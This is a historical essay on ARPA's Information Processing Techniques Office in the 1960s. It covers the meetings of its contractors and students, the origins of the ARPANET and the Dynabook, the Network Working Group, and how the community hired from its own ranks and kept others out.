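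The online chronology entry *Wesley Clark Suggests the Use of Interface Message Processors on ARPANET* notes that Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, had already developed the idea of an "interface computer" in 1966. The entry dates the Ann Arbor session to April 1967, but Taylor thought the meeting took place before the spring. It must have happened after Roberts started work around the beginning of 1967 and before October, when he gave a paper that discussed the lines between IMPs. April is plausible, but these limits allow other months.

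Kleinrock and Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, told Pelkey about a different meeting that they considered critical. They remembered spending two days in Washington in the spring of 1967 with Keith Uncapher of RAND and Elmer Shapiro of the Stanford Research Institute. When Pelkey asked Taylor about it, he recalled a meeting with Uncapher and Baran but not what they had decided. Kleinrock, Baran, Uncapher and Shapiro were all at the RAND meeting on 31 October, which was about the specification of the IMP. Pelkey had heard that the Washington meeting was about the same subject. Two decades later, Kleinrock and Baran may have combined two events or misremembered the date or place of one. But Kleinrock's letter mentions earlier ARPA meetings with a larger group, so there could well have been one in Washington too.

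### The meeting at Alta

In a local account, *Remembering the role Utah played in getting the internet started*, Williams (2019) wrote that computer scientists and government officials met in 1968 at Rustler Lodge, in the Utah ski resort of Alta, and mapped out what became the ARPANET. He attributed this history to the University of Utah and noted that very little information about the meeting had survived.

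The meeting may have been that year's PI meeting. Taylor had held the 1967 meeting at a contractor's university, and Alta is near Salt Lake City, so Evans would have been a natural host. But Williams gives no agenda or list of participants, and the "officials" at the lodge could equally have been there for a smaller planning session.

The people at Alta did not invent the basic design. Clark had suggested the IMP in 1967, Roberts had described the network in public that October, and Kleinrock's colleagues were planning the specification by November. *High Performance Networking & Storage*, a University of Utah display about the university's part in computing history, also dates the idea in the car to 1967 and does not mention Alta. It records that Taylor and Roberts signed the programme plan in 1968, and that ARPA asked for bids on four IMPs after its director approved the plan. If the meeting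 at Alta came early in 1968, the participants may have discussed the plan, the specification or the choice of sites. That would be a real contribution, and a visitor might fairly have called it mapping out the network, but nobody has produced evidence of such a discussion.

### Why the contractors joined

The contractors might have joined because the discussion in Ann Arbor persuaded them, because Clark's design made joining easier, or because IPTO controlled their funding.

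At the meeting, all the investigators learned at once that the network was going ahead. This matters because a network is of little use to its first member and becomes more useful to each member as others join. An investigator who heard about it from Taylor in private could wait to see whether anybody else took it seriously, but in Ann Arbor he could see his colleagues already arguing about how to connect their machines. There is little evidence that anyone was persuaded at the meeting. None of the witnesses described an investigator who arrived opposed to the network and left in favour of it, and Licklider's staff at MIT needed convincing afterwards.

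Clark's design made joining easy enough to ask of every laboratory. It also let Roberts hire a company to build the network without first getting every laboratory to agree on how it should work, so a reluctant site could no longer hold up the others. The design made it easier to share a computer, but it gave the owner no new reason to do so.

Money best explains why reluctant investigators joined the network. Clark thought that many investigators had joined enthusiastically, but that others were "encouraged in or demanded in", which was quite painful for those who lacked enthusiasm. Money had already secured SDC's help with Taylor's early networking experiment. If Walden was right that IPTO hoped to buy fewer mainframes, an investigator who refused to share his computer had reason to worry that IPTO would not pay for his next one.

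Still, the office did not force everyone to connect. Clark kept his own laboratory off the network, and this does not seem to have hurt him, since Taylor later suggested St. Louis as the site for a computer to serve the whole network. Clark declined that too. His case is a weak test of the office's leverage because he had no large machine that others wanted to use. A better test would be a contractor who had one and refused to connect it.

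Control of the money also does not explain which sites joined first. Kleinrock had written his doctoral thesis on networks that store messages and pass them on, when, he said, nobody believed they could be built. The ARPANET gave him one to measure. Engelbart wanted to provide its information service, and Evans was eager to put some of his department's resources into it. All three had their own uses for the network and would probably have joined without pressure. IPTO could therefore start with willing sites and leave most of the reluctant ones until it had something working to show them. Clark was sure that the office had to push people at first, but he doubted that it had to for long.

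### Other ways for results to travel

The plan also depended on results that reached Roberts by other routes, and each route had different strengths.

Technical reports conveyed the most detail, but only to people who knew they existed. At RAND, Baran had designed a network without a central switch, and RAND published the work in 1964. Licklider told Pelkey that he had known about it, probably from an Air Force study group, but that others in ARPA's network group did not know until "very late". Kleinrock's thesis also came out as a book in 1964 but, in his words, "lay fallow". Roberts asked him for help partly because the two had shared an office at MIT, and Kleinrock had already done the analysis in his thesis.

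Public conferences reached people whom ARPA did not fund. At a symposium on operating systems in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in October 1967, Roberts presented a plan to connect the IMPs with telephone lines carrying 2,400 bits per second. Roger Scantlebury then presented the work of Davies's group in Britain, which used much faster lines. After returning home, he reported that the British ideas seemed to be ahead of anything proposed in the United States. Roberts adopted the group's word "packet" and raised the speed of his lines to 50,000 bits per second.

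The change greatly shortened the wait for anyone at a terminal. Roberts put a sensible packet at around 1,000 bits, which a line takes 0.42 seconds to send at 2,400 bits per second and 0.02 seconds at 50,000. Each IMP has to receive a whole packet before sending it on, so a packet that crosses three lines takes 1.25 seconds on the slow network and 0.06 seconds on the fast one, not counting the reply. Roberts had written in his Gatlinburg paper that interactive work needed a response within a tenth of a second to one second, and the slow lines would often have taken longer than that.

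According to Roberts, an ARPA manager, the public conference in Gatlinburg was also where he and Baran first "really sat down" to talk about the network in detail. Baran's report was three years old by then. Roberts went on to use Baran's method of routing messages as a starting point.

Sharing software let a laboratory use a result without rebuilding it from a description. Walden recalled that ARPA's users of Lisp, a programming language popular in artificial intelligence, exchanged programs well before the network existed. Most groups found this harder because their computers stored numbers and letters differently. Even good software might need someone to promote it. Taylor offered Berkeley's ARPA-funded time-sharing system to SDS, which had made the computer it ran on. The company's head, Max Palevsky, told him that the Berkeley researchers were playing in a sandbox, and Taylor threw him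 out. A few minutes later, one of Palevsky's employees came back and asked how he could help. He then demonstrated the system to customers on the terminal in Taylor's office until 19 of them were ready to buy. SDS sold it as the 940, the model that the Stanford Research Institute used on the original ARPANET.

Taylor had learned what individual contractors feared by visiting them, and small working groups did most of the specification. A PI meeting was better suited to a problem that involved all the computers' owners at once, such as how to connect the machines when each owner preferred his own method. Its weakness was that only ARPA's contractors took part. Davies had already developed an interface computer in Britain, but Clark had to think of one himself in Ann Arbor, and Roberts did not hear about the faster lines until he went to a conference open to outsiders.

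## The conferences for graduate students

The conferences for graduate students grew out of a remark at a PI meeting, according to Alan Kay's 1992 memoir, *The Early History of Smalltalk*. Kay was studying at the University of Utah when the office held that year's meeting at Alta and invited the Utah students to listen. He describes about 20 contractors with the students in a ring around them. Towards the end of the three days, Taylor asked the students for comments. John Warnock said that they would all soon be colleagues, so ARPA should hold a similar meeting for them every year. Kay adds that the students "did all the real work anyway", though Warnock may not have said this aloud. Taylor liked Warnock's idea and arranged the first conference for the next summer.

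Kay's account also makes it very likely that the gathering at Rustler Lodge in Alta was the 1968 PI meeting. He does not mention any planning of the network there.

The witnesses credit different people with the idea. Taylor credited himself in a 1988 interview with Pelkey, according to the Computer History Museum's transcript. History of Computer Communications' summary of another Pelkey interview, *Steve Crocker*, names Daniel Slotnick, a computer designer at the University of Illinois, where the first conference took place. All three accounts could be true if Warnock proposed the idea, Taylor accepted it and Slotnick offered to host. Kay's account is the fullest, and he had little reason to invent a story that credits a fellow student.

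The first conference was almost certainly in July 1968. Taylor told Pelkey that it "could have been" in 1967 and that Barry Wessler would know. But the 1967 PI meeting was in Michigan, and the one at Alta came a year later. History of Computer Communications' *Host-to-Host Software* dates the first conference to July 1968 and says Wessler became Roberts's assistant only early that year. Taylor sent Wessler to represent him because Wessler was the only person in the office under 30.

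Vinton Cerf, who attended as a student from UCLA and later helped design the internet's protocols, described the conferences in *An Interview with Vinton Cerf* (O'Neill, 1990). Each year, he said, Wessler held a two- or three-day retreat meant to mirror the PI meeting. The students reported on their work, and Wessler discussed it with them in detail. The office did not hold the retreats regularly after he left. Wessler was still working for IPTO in August, apparently of 1970, according to History of Computer Communications, so he could have run three of them, though only the first has a firm date and place.

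None of these witnesses said how many students attended or who chose them. Crocker represented MIT, Cerf represented UCLA, and Kay and Warnock both came from Utah, so each laboratory may have sent one or two people. If the professors chose the students, they still influenced the conference from a distance, because a student who got on badly with his adviser was unlikely to be sent.

### Without the professors

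Cerf, Kay and Taylor did not explain why the professors had to stay away. Warnock argued that the students would soon be colleagues and needed a meeting like their elders'. Cerf thought the most important benefit was that the students got to know each other and learned what the other groups were doing. Neither purpose strictly required the office to exclude anyone, so the reasons for excluding professors must lie in how their presence would have changed the meetings.

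The investigators' absence would certainly have changed who spoke. At Alta the students sat around the edge and commented when Taylor invited them to, near the end of the meeting. Without the investigator, who normally spoke for the laboratory, a student had to present the work himself and answer for all of it.

A student might also be more willing to admit difficulties to other students. He needed some courage to say, in front of the adviser who would have to approve his thesis, that its central idea was not working or that he had never understood it. Other students were less likely to hold such an admission against him, and some probably had the same trouble. This benefit is plausible, but neither Kay nor Cerf remembered anyone making such an admission.

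The professors were absent, but the conference was not private, because Wessler attended for the office that paid for everybody's research. When O'Neill asked Cerf whether he had dealt with ARPA through his principal investigator, Cerf said no and gave Wessler's retreats as an example of how closely the office's managers followed the work. The conference therefore gave IPTO a second source of information about its laboratories. A student could tell Wessler over dinner about a failed program that his investigator had left out of the notebook summary. A careful student would have realised this and protected his laboratory, so the office may have learned less than it hoped.

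The conferences more clearly affected who met whom. Many of the investigators already knew each other from MIT or earlier PI meetings, whereas a student usually knew another laboratory through its papers or his own professor. At the conference he could meet the person who had written a program he wanted to use, without needing an introduction from someone senior.

Students had other ways to meet people, however. *The Power Of The Context* (Kay, 2004) has a long passage about how well the ARPA community treated its students. One sentence of it says that Taylor set up the yearly conference "to further embed us in the larger research processes and collegial relationships". When Kay and his friends visited Lincoln Laboratory, the investigator Bert Sutherland was delighted to show them around. At the Stanford Research Institute, Bill English, who had invented the mouse with Engelbart, would drop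 what he was doing for a visiting student. After Kay's doctorate, Roberts put him in charge of a committee whose members included Marvin Minsky. Kay concluded that people across the community generally regarded students as "world-class researchers who didn't have PhDs yet".

Kay was speaking at the award of an engineering prize he shared with Taylor and two other colleagues from PARC, so he had good reason to be generous. His memoir is a little less positive. On his first day at Utah he found a pile of tapes on his desk with a note asking him to make a broken programming language work, and he remarked that the newest student always got the newest dirty task. Crocker, at a public event in 2014, called graduate students the "second lowest form of life in the university". But Kay's task led him to Simula, a Norwegian language that inspired most of his later ideas. ARPA's senior researchers gave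 students menial work but also took them seriously, and the conference was one of several ways they did so.

### Illinois, July 1968

The students met at Allerton House in Illinois, which Cerf remembered as "Allerton, Pennsylvania". Wessler chaired the meeting and used it to promote the ARPANET, for which the office was then seeking bids from companies. Crocker told Pelkey that Wessler kept trying to interest the students in the network and in problems such as sharing files. Nobody protested, but the students cared about artificial intelligence, graphics and other fashionable subjects, and the pitch "just sort of fell flat".

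Their indifference suggests that the students did not feel obliged to show enthusiasm to please their funder. It also shows that a meeting can fail to spread a plan. The students had less reason to resist the network than the professors who had argued in Ann Arbor the year before, because they had no computers to defend. They also had less reason to help, because none of their theses depended on it.

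Kay had come to talk about the FLEX Machine, a small computer that he and Ed Cheadle, an engineer at a local aerospace company, had been designing since early 1967. They intended it to sit on a desk and be used by one person who was not a computer professional. They could afford at most 16,000 words of memory, each 16 bits long, so most of the systems they admired were too big for it. For the conference, Kay put the whole design on one chart, two feet by three. The chart showed the structure of the machine's "objects" (self-contained units that combine data with the procedures for using them), its compiler, and a simple editor for text and pictures. He remembered the talk as a success.

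An early plasma panel that Kay saw on a tour of the university mattered more to him. The Illinois researchers had made a one-inch square of glass and neon gas in which they could light individual spots on command. Kay called it the first flat-panel display. FLEX used a cathode-ray tube, the bulky glass tube found in old television sets. With a flat screen, the computer might one day fit on the back of its display, and Kay spent the rest of the conference working out when that would be possible.

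He based his estimate on Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling about every year. At that rate, a circuit that filled 1,000 chips in 1968 would fit on one by 1978, because ten doublings multiply the number of components by 1,024. Kay's own estimate was the late 1970s or early 1980s, which seemed too far off to worry about.

### From the panel to the Dynabook

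Kay had a possible form for a portable computer by the end of the conference, but no clear idea of who would use it or how. He worked out both later that year. At RAND he tried GRAIL, a system that recognised what a person drew or wrote on a tablet with a pen, and decided at once that the FLEX interface was "all wrong". But GRAIL needed a large computer to itself, and he could not see how to fit anything like it into a small one.

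A month later Kay visited Seymour Papert at MIT, whose group had designed a programming language called LOGO and was teaching it to children in Lexington. Kay had first heard of Papert's ideas that spring, when Minsky attacked traditional schooling at a meeting in Park City, Utah. Now he watched children write real programs. Engelbart had compared the personal computer to a car, which people can learn to drive in their teens. Kay came to see the computer as a medium, like print, which people have to learn in childhood if they are to think with it.

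He then built a cardboard model of a computer the size of a notebook, with a keyboard and a stylus. By pouring in lead pellets, he found that the computer would have to weigh less than two pounds. Since ARPA was starting to experiment with sending packets by radio, he expected the machine to have a wireless network connection. He eventually called it the Dynabook. In 1992 he wrote his memoir on a five-pound notebook computer, which he described as an "Interim Dynabook".

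The conference gave Kay an occasion to pull FLEX together and an audience for it, and it let him see the display while the design was fresh in his mind. Other students may also have contributed. The Computer History Museum's *The 40th Anniversary of the Dynabook* (2008), the notice for an event at which Kay spoke, says the display led to "discussions" about putting FLEX on the back of it, whereas Kay's memoir mentions only his own calculations. The conference was not the source of FLEX, which Kay and Cheadle had started more than a year earlier, or of the idea of a computer for children, which came from Minsky and Papert.

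Kay might also have heard about the panel without the conference. An engineer who had worked for Hewlett-Packard in Colorado recalled on SIGCIS, the computing historians' mailing list, that his laboratory was experimenting with the same display at about that time, because his boss was an Illinois graduate who had kept up his connections there. People who built displays were therefore already hearing about the panel. Kay would probably have learned of it within a few years, though perhaps not when he had his whole machine on one chart and was ready to see how the panel could be used.

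Historians disagree about when the Dynabook began. The museum's notice dates the idea to 1968, as does the caption to a picture of the model in Kay's 2004 remarks. Brian Dear, a historian of PLATO, the Illinois teaching system for which the panel was intended, argued for 1972 in a message to the mailing list in December 2014. Kay had told Dear that seeing the panel was his "aha" moment. But Kay spent 1968 and 1969 on a dissertation about FLEX, and judging from that work, Dear thought the Dynabook was still only "a gleam in his eye". He believed Kay worked it out after reaching PARC and published it in 1972. The Hewlett-Packard engineer, who had designed the display that Kay used with FLEX, agreed with Dear. He also said that Kay had credited his "aha" moment to a pocket calculator, the HP-35.

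The two dates mostly refer to different things. Kay seems to have had the main elements of the idea by the end of 1968, but the published design dates from 1972. He wrote that he spent much of his time at Stanford after his doctorate thinking about "notebook KiddyKomputers". The evidence for the earlier date is weaker than its repetition suggests, because the memoir, the caption and probably the museum's notice all rely on Kay's word. A dated photograph of the cardboard model, or a letter from 1968 that describes it, would be much better evidence. The conference itself is better supported, since Dear accepts that Kay saw the panel there in 1968.

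### The Network Working Group

The students who ignored Wessler's pitch belonged to the same generation as the members of the Network Working Group, which soon designed the ARPANET's first protocols, or rules for exchanging messages. Crocker went to both the group's first meeting and the Illinois conference, which took place within weeks of each other, so one might suppose that the group grew out of the conference.

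In June 1968 Roberts asked Shapiro, of the Stanford Research Institute, to bring together representatives of the first four sites. According to History of Computer Communications, they met in early July, shortly before the conference. Crocker, formally a student at MIT, came from UCLA, where he was working that summer. Steve Carr came from Utah, Ron Stoughton from Santa Barbara and Jeff Rulifson from the Stanford Research Institute. They had many questions about how the computers would connect and what they would send each other, but no answers, and decided only that they should meet again.

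Crocker later put the first meetings in August instead, which would place them after the conference. He gave that date in ICANN's *A Conversation with Steve Crocker and Leonard Kleinrock* (2014), recorded at a meeting of the organization, which coordinates internet names and addresses. Even so, the conference could hardly have introduced the founders. Crocker is the only one of the four whom *History of Computer Communications* names among the students in Illinois, and it says that Carr was not there. Cerf was there, but he and Crocker had been friends since high school.

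ARPA had kept professors out of the conference, but they stayed out of the Working Group by choice. The group consisted largely of students because more senior people did not want the job. Taylor had wanted staff programmers, people who were "not just graduate students". But the job meant building the hardware connection from scratch and modifying the computer's operating system to make room for the new software. Crocker said in 2014 that this did not attract researchers with careers and reputations, so they handed it to students and junior staff.

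The members had no charter and no instructions. They visited each other's laboratories partly to solve their problems and partly, Crocker admitted, to travel at somebody else's expense, which he called a "boondoggling mechanism". He kept expecting someone in authority to arrive from Washington or Boston with the real plan. In February 1969 Heart invited the site representatives to BBN, and they went hoping somebody would tell them what to do. The BBN engineers had not expected graduate students. They had thought hard about moving bits quickly and reliably between IMPs, but hardly at all about what the large computers would do with them. The students realised they were in charge of that part.

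The following month they decided to write down their ideas, and Crocker offered to organise the notes, but he couldn't start because he was afraid of seeming presumptuous. One night he got around this by making the rules as loose as possible. Anyone could write a note. It could raise a question without answering it or propose a design that nobody had built, and it needed only a title, a date, and the author's name and institution. He would number each note once it was written. He labelled every one a "Request for Comments", to make clear that it was not authoritative, and sent out the first on 7 April 1969. In *Documentation Conventions*, Crocker (1970) set out the rules again, asking for notes that were "timely rather than polished". He also stated that membership of the group was "not closed", though in practice it was for people from existing or potential ARPANET sites. The notes let people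 in the group see each other's plans before those plans were final, as Licklider had wanted in 1963.

Crocker said the members designed the protocols as thin layers that others could build on, replace or bypass, because they did not know what people would want from the network. A basic protocol let a program on one computer exchange messages with a program on another. Separate protocols used it to transfer files or to let a person log in to a distant machine. A programmer with a new use for the network could add a protocol for it on top of the basic one without changing the others.

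The students were less free than this suggests. ARPA had listened to their ideas in Illinois, but now it was waiting for their software. Cerf told O'Neill that Roberts insisted they make decisions and get the protocols running at every site, and that he sometimes rejected a design and made them start again. When Roberts was unhappy he would "holler at Steve" Crocker, who took the blame and went back to the group to work out a solution. After a long series of meetings without agreement, Wessler visited Crocker and ordered him to drop part of the protocol.

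The conferences may have helped the group later, as more sites joined. Cerf said that many of the people he met at them became active in the ARPANET, and he named Crocker, Jon Postel and Bob Metcalfe. Postel edited the Requests for Comments for decades, and Metcalfe later invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers within a building. Both joined a team that Crocker organised to help sites connect their machines. But ARPA funded a limited number of laboratories, and their students who worked on networks would have met anyway. Cerf already worked with Crocker and Postel at UCLA. Only Metcalfe came from elsewhere, and Cerf did not say that the two of them first met at a conference.

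## Shared identity, recruitment and exclusion

In later interviews and memoirs, researchers IPTO had funded often spoke of "the ARPA community". They hired from it, and IPTO drew most of its directors from it. In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, Newell was not sure how much of a community had existed in the 1960s. He remembered very close working relationships among a few places, chiefly MIT, Stanford and his own university, Carnegie. Even Carnegie, he said, was "not strongly tied in and not isolated either".

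Licklider remembered more of a community than Newell did. In an interview that Telepolis quotes, he said that he encouraged his researchers to visit each other and got "our gang together" at computer society meetings, where they stayed up late talking and drank a little. He thought that this produced a community and then a field. Licklider had founded the programme and had more reason than Newell to see a community in it. But they may have been describing the same thing, since a group small enough to sit together at a few tables is about as large as the one Newell remembered.

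### What the members had in common

Kay thought the members shared a vision, which he summed up in 2004 as interactive computing that would be an intellectual partner for people on a worldwide network. He argued that IPTO's directors could fund opposing views because they did not break this vision down into specific goals. His example was Engelbart, who wanted computers to help groups of people think, and McCarthy, who wanted computers that could reason for themselves. Both needed a computer that responded immediately. According to Newell, McCarthy spent a large part of the early 1960s on time-sharing because he believed nobody could make progress in artificial intelligence without it.

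Kay's summary probably overstates how united the researchers were. Roberts told Norberg in 1989 that the investigators would have voted against the ARPANET if he had asked them, so not all of them wanted the worldwide network yet. Newell also rejected a suggestion that everyone at the PI meetings of the late 1960s was working on the same problem. Many of the programming researchers doubted that artificial intelligence was a serious subject. Some thought it close to immoral, because computers ought to serve people, and would have liked to "kick the whole part out". The members did agree that a person should be able to work directly with a computer, and this was enough to make their tools useful to one another.

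IPTO's researchers also shared a name, "ARPA", although outsiders could learn from it only who paid them. The name made it easy to tell who belonged, and it encouraged a certain self-importance. Newell said that the researchers saw themselves as the whole of computer science rather than one part of it. The artificial intelligence researchers had found their own name earlier, at a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, which Newell thought had created "something of a sense of identity". He called the PI meetings "reinforcement devices" for a community that the contracts supported.

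The meetings could reinforce the community because the same people kept coming back. Newell said that when members of a community meet, they mostly continue earlier conversations, over lunch and between sessions. Someone who hears a rival speak every winter learns how far to trust his promises and which of his objections to take seriously. Both also know they will meet again, which gives them reason to argue fairly and avoid claims that will look foolish in a year. None of the witnesses gave this explanation, but it would help account for how the programming and artificial intelligence researchers stayed in one group despite their low opinion of each other's work.

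Newell probably missed the 1967 meeting. He had thought it "kind of silly" that "those bastards" wanted all the investigators in one place.

### Hiring from the community

IPTO's directorship at first passed largely between acquaintances. Telepolis describes each director as choosing his successor, but Taylor told McJones that ARPA hired Sutherland on Licklider's recommendation, and that Licklider and Sutherland then recruited Taylor as Sutherland's deputy. Roberts said that everyone understood from his first day that he would take over the office. For about a year he was its "chief scientist", wrote his own job description, and learned the work while Taylor handled the paperwork. Taylor, however, remembered recruiting him as programme manager for the network. Both accounts could be right, since a good programme manager was an obvious candidate for director.

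Roberts also looked for staff in the laboratories the office funded, and hired Robert Kahn from BBN because he needed somebody who understood networks. He deliberately kept the staff very small. In the armed services' research offices, he had seen officers with perhaps $200,000 a year hand it out $10,000 at a time. He thought no capable manager would take such a job, so he gave each of his staff about $10 million to manage.

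A director from the research community had an authority that an outsider lacked. Newell thought that Roberts could start a project of his own, such as the ARPANET, because other researchers respected him as a researcher. Newell said this right "comes with your standing in the field". Colonel David Russell, who came to the office from the military and later ran it, could not have started such a project.

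But hiring from the community also meant that funding could go to friends. Roberts and Sutherland had worked together at Lincoln Laboratory, where Roberts was leading a research group without a formal appointment. When Sutherland became director of IPTO, he returned and asked whether Roberts needed funding, and Roberts got the money. This may well have been a good decision, since Sutherland knew the work at first hand. But an equally able researcher who had never worked with him would have had to get his attention some other way.

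Taylor hired in the same way after he left government. He told McJones that for his research group at Xerox PARC he wanted people who accepted his vision, but above all people he "knew to be really good". Newell joked that, in Taylor's view, "the only good people in the world to hire are ARPA people". Taylor found several such people at the failing Berkeley Computer Corporation. Butler Lampson, Chuck Thacker, Peter Deutsch and others there had worked on Project Genie, the time-sharing project at Berkeley that Taylor had funded. At PARC, people from this group designed the Alto, an early personal computer.

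PARC's researchers continued to think of themselves as part of ARPA. They took a $40,000 contract from the agency because only ARPA contractors could have full use of the ARPANET. Xerox could easily have done without the money, and Newell thought the researchers would much rather have paid the $40,000 themselves.

Two contractors whom Taylor had funded helped him too. Evans created a job for him at Utah when he left the Pentagon, and Clark recommended him to Pake, who was setting up PARC. A director who serves a short term and then returns to research will usually need a job from the people he has funded, though there is no evidence that Taylor treated Evans and Clark well in the hope of getting one.

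### The choice of BBN

Taylor explained his choice of BBN to build the ARPANET twice, twenty years apart, and the two versions differ.

In 2008 Taylor told McJones that a group of evaluators had voted for either Sylvania or Raytheon, which he could never keep straight, and had put BBN second. He overruled them. He said that BBN had a research culture like that of the laboratories he funded, and that engineers with a corporate culture working at a place like Stanford would have been "oil and water". In the 1988 interview published by the Computer History Museum, Pelkey asked him whether the choice had been close. Taylor said no, because BBN could work with the contractors "an order of magnitude more effectively" than any other bidder. He added that BBN had a stronger record of research on computer systems, but he did not mention a vote.

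The reason for the choice is much the same in both versions. Both could be true if Taylor meant in 1988 that he himself had never been in doubt, although anyone who read only that interview would assume that BBN had won the evaluation. The evidence for the vote is Taylor's memory forty years later, which was poor. He dated the vote to late 1967 or early 1968, but ARPA was still seeking bids in July 1968. The story also credits him with seeing what a committee had missed. But an official has little to gain by inventing a formal result that he set aside, particularly if he had hired an administrator, Al Blue, partly to make sure that the evaluation followed government rules. The evaluators' scores would show whether BBN won.

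Taylor said that he and Roberts had discussed the criteria at length before they asked for bids. If the criteria included the ability to work with the contractors, the evaluators had presumably already considered it, and Taylor counted it a second time. If not, the company that won the evaluation lost because of a criterion nobody had told it about.

The test was still relevant to the job. The contractor would need many conversations with local staff to connect an IMP at every site, and people who already share a technical language can get through them faster. This would have mattered much less for a contract to supply a finished part. Cultural fit is a better guide to collaboration when the buyer can name the skill he means by it and check whether a bidder has it. Taylor could check BBN's record in systems research, but a "research culture" is much harder to check, and a bidder whose staff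 have worked with the buyer's friends will seem to have more of it.

BBN had personal ties to several people in ARPA's community. Licklider had been a vice-president there, McCarthy had worked on one of the first time-sharing systems there, and Clark had named his friend Heart, who worked at BBN, as a man who could build the IMPs. Newell described a "Charles River mafia" of people from MIT and BBN who went to each other's houses in the evening to talk. He insisted that the money these people received was no sign of bias, because MIT was one of the world's great technical institutions. He may have been right, but a newcomer with an equally good design could not have gained those social ties by writing a better proposal.

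BBN built a network that worked, so Taylor's choice was at least sound, though nobody knows how the other company would have done. A similar culture did not prevent misunderstandings, such as the engineers' surprise that the sites had sent graduate students to meet them.

Kahn's career is a further reason for doubt. Taylor described him as the theorist on BBN's team, who asked so many questions in design meetings that the systems engineers told him to back off. Taylor said this while disputing Kahn's share of the credit, so it may be unfair. But if it is accurate, Kahn fitted in least of anyone on the team, and Roberts still hired him later for his knowledge of networks. By 1979 Kahn was director of IPTO.

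### Those outside

IPTO invited the researchers it funded to its meetings, so those without a contract also missed a chance to learn what the office might want next. Roberts admitted that finding projects was "generally … very introverted". He and his staff would, for instance, go to MIT to see what new things people there were proposing.

A university could also drop out, as Michigan did. It had ARPA contracts and hosted the 1967 PI meeting. Newell recalled that "they were there last Sunday" and then, somehow, they were not. His interviewer had heard from either Taylor or Roberts that Michigan was developing graphics on a new IBM computer and had great trouble getting its time-sharing to work. The office decided that it was in effect subsidising IBM and ended the contract. Newell said that everybody had had trouble with that machine, and wondered whether the Michigan researchers had simply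 been too staid. He did not know, because only the programme managers and the investigators concerned knew why a contract ended, while other members heard gossip.

Even at a favoured university, some people were left out. McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford was well funded, but as far as Newell could see, none of its money reached the computer science department. George Forsythe, the department's head, used to agonise to Newell about how to get a little more from the university. Newell also noticed that the three universities at the top of the early national rankings, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie, were all strong in artificial intelligence. The next university that was strong in the field ranked far below them, and other departments envied the top three.

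Nearly all women were outside as well. The investigators whom Taylor, Roberts and Newell named in connection with the PI meetings were all men, although women were doing this kind of research. Roberts mentioned Karma Forgie, who worked on speech at Lincoln Laboratory and later joined his group, and Kay named Adele Goldberg as one of his two closest colleagues at PARC. IPTO could exclude women without a rule against them because it invited the heads of projects, whom it had found through reputation and acquaintance in a profession where men ran almost every laboratory. Newell gave an idea of the attitudes involved when he said that programming was at first "something that little girls do" and then became something that mathematicians do.

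### In defence of a small group

One can reply that the community worked because it was small. Kay put good will first among its virtues, ahead of brilliant people, and good will is easier among people who know each other. Newell said that by the 1980s ARPA had about 250 computing contractors. "They don't know me and I don't know them," he said, and he doubted that they formed a community at all. A group that size could hardly have argued the way the investigators did at their meetings in the late 1960s.

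A small group of trusted people also gave the office quick advice. Before Roberts started a large programme on speech understanding, he asked the investigators one by one whether computers would be powerful enough in about five years to make the work useful. They could tell him whether anyone had already done the work and whether it was likely to succeed. He called this a kind of peer review and thought many of them did not realise they were doing it.

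But the advisers had interests in common, and a small group has nobody to point them out. They had been reluctant to share their computers over the ARPANET. According to Roberts, some also wanted him to stop the ILLIAC IV, a giant computer that the office was paying the University of Illinois to design, because they wanted the money. Newell later called the machine an expensive failure, so their self-interest may have led them to the right answer. Roberts disagreed because Congress liked big projects, and he believed the ILLIAC brought in more money than it cost.

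The office was not completely closed to outsiders. Roberts said that people came in "off the street" with proposals, and that he funded work on packet radio at the University of Hawaii, where he had known nobody. The office later tried to bring in more universities, including Columbia. These cases weaken the charge that outsiders had no chance, but they also weaken the defence of exclusivity, because the community survived the arrival of strangers. Frank argument may require a small meeting, but not one where everyone holds a contract from the same office. IPTO could have kept a few seats each year for people it did not fund.

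### Money and meetings

Much of what the members later credited to the community would probably have happened without the PI meetings, because many of them already knew each other. In 1962 Roberts, Licklider, Alan Perlis of Carnegie and others stayed up all night talking at an Air Force conference in Virginia on the future of computing, and Roberts traced his interest in networks to those conversations. Taylor credited Licklider, who left IPTO in 1964, with starting the PI meetings, but Newell's interviewer could confirm none before 1967 and thought there had probably been one in 1966. If he was right, IPTO's researchers had held contracts for three or four years before the office began to hold regular meetings for them.

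Membership also depended far more on money than on attendance. Carnegie kept its place although Newell apparently stayed away in 1967, while Michigan, which hosted that year's meeting, lost its place when its contract ended. The hiring is no better evidence of the meetings' influence. Taylor had paid for Project Genie and used its system, so he would have known how good its programmers were even if he had never held a PI meeting. Any funder who gave a few laboratories most of the money in a new field would also have ended up with most of the field's experienced people.

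Shared computers and software also held the laboratories together. Stanford and MIT bought the same kind of computer and could exchange programs. When Raj Reddy moved from Stanford to Carnegie, he brought graduate students and a Stanford programming language with him. Newell thought that the community changed most around 1970, when the ARPANET arrived. For several years anyone on the network could use MIT's main artificial intelligence computer without a password, and people all over the country found and copied an unpublished paper of Minsky's there. The ARPANET had this effect because it connected people who already knew each other, and Newell thought that a network does little for people who don't.

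The meetings are most likely to have mattered where they introduced people whom neither money nor a shared past would have brought together. McCarthy and Minsky did not need a PI meeting to keep in touch. A programming researcher in California who distrusted artificial intelligence had little reason to talk to Minsky, but a yearly meeting put them in the same room. This applies more strongly to newcomers and to people who had never worked at MIT or Lincoln Laboratory.

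A proper test would compare laboratories that had similar contracts but different access to the meetings, and IPTO never created that situation. The closest evidence comes from the 1980s, when the office's budget grew from about $50 million a year to more than $200 million and Newell found less of a community than before. So money was not enough to create one. But the number of contractors and the range of their subjects had also grown, and either change could have weakened the community.

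## What studies of scientific meetings have measured

Studies of other scientific meetings have compared researchers who met with researchers who didn't, a comparison that is missing for ARPA's meetings. At Harvard, experimenters randomly assigned who would meet whom, and in New Orleans a hurricane prevented several thousand political scientists from meeting. These studies give rough answers about whether meetings produce new collaborations and spread findings.

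### Selection and a fair comparison

People who attend a meeting already differ from those who don't. They wanted to come, and usually an organiser thought they were promising. If they do better afterwards because of these differences, that is a selection effect. The counterfactual effect of the meeting is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

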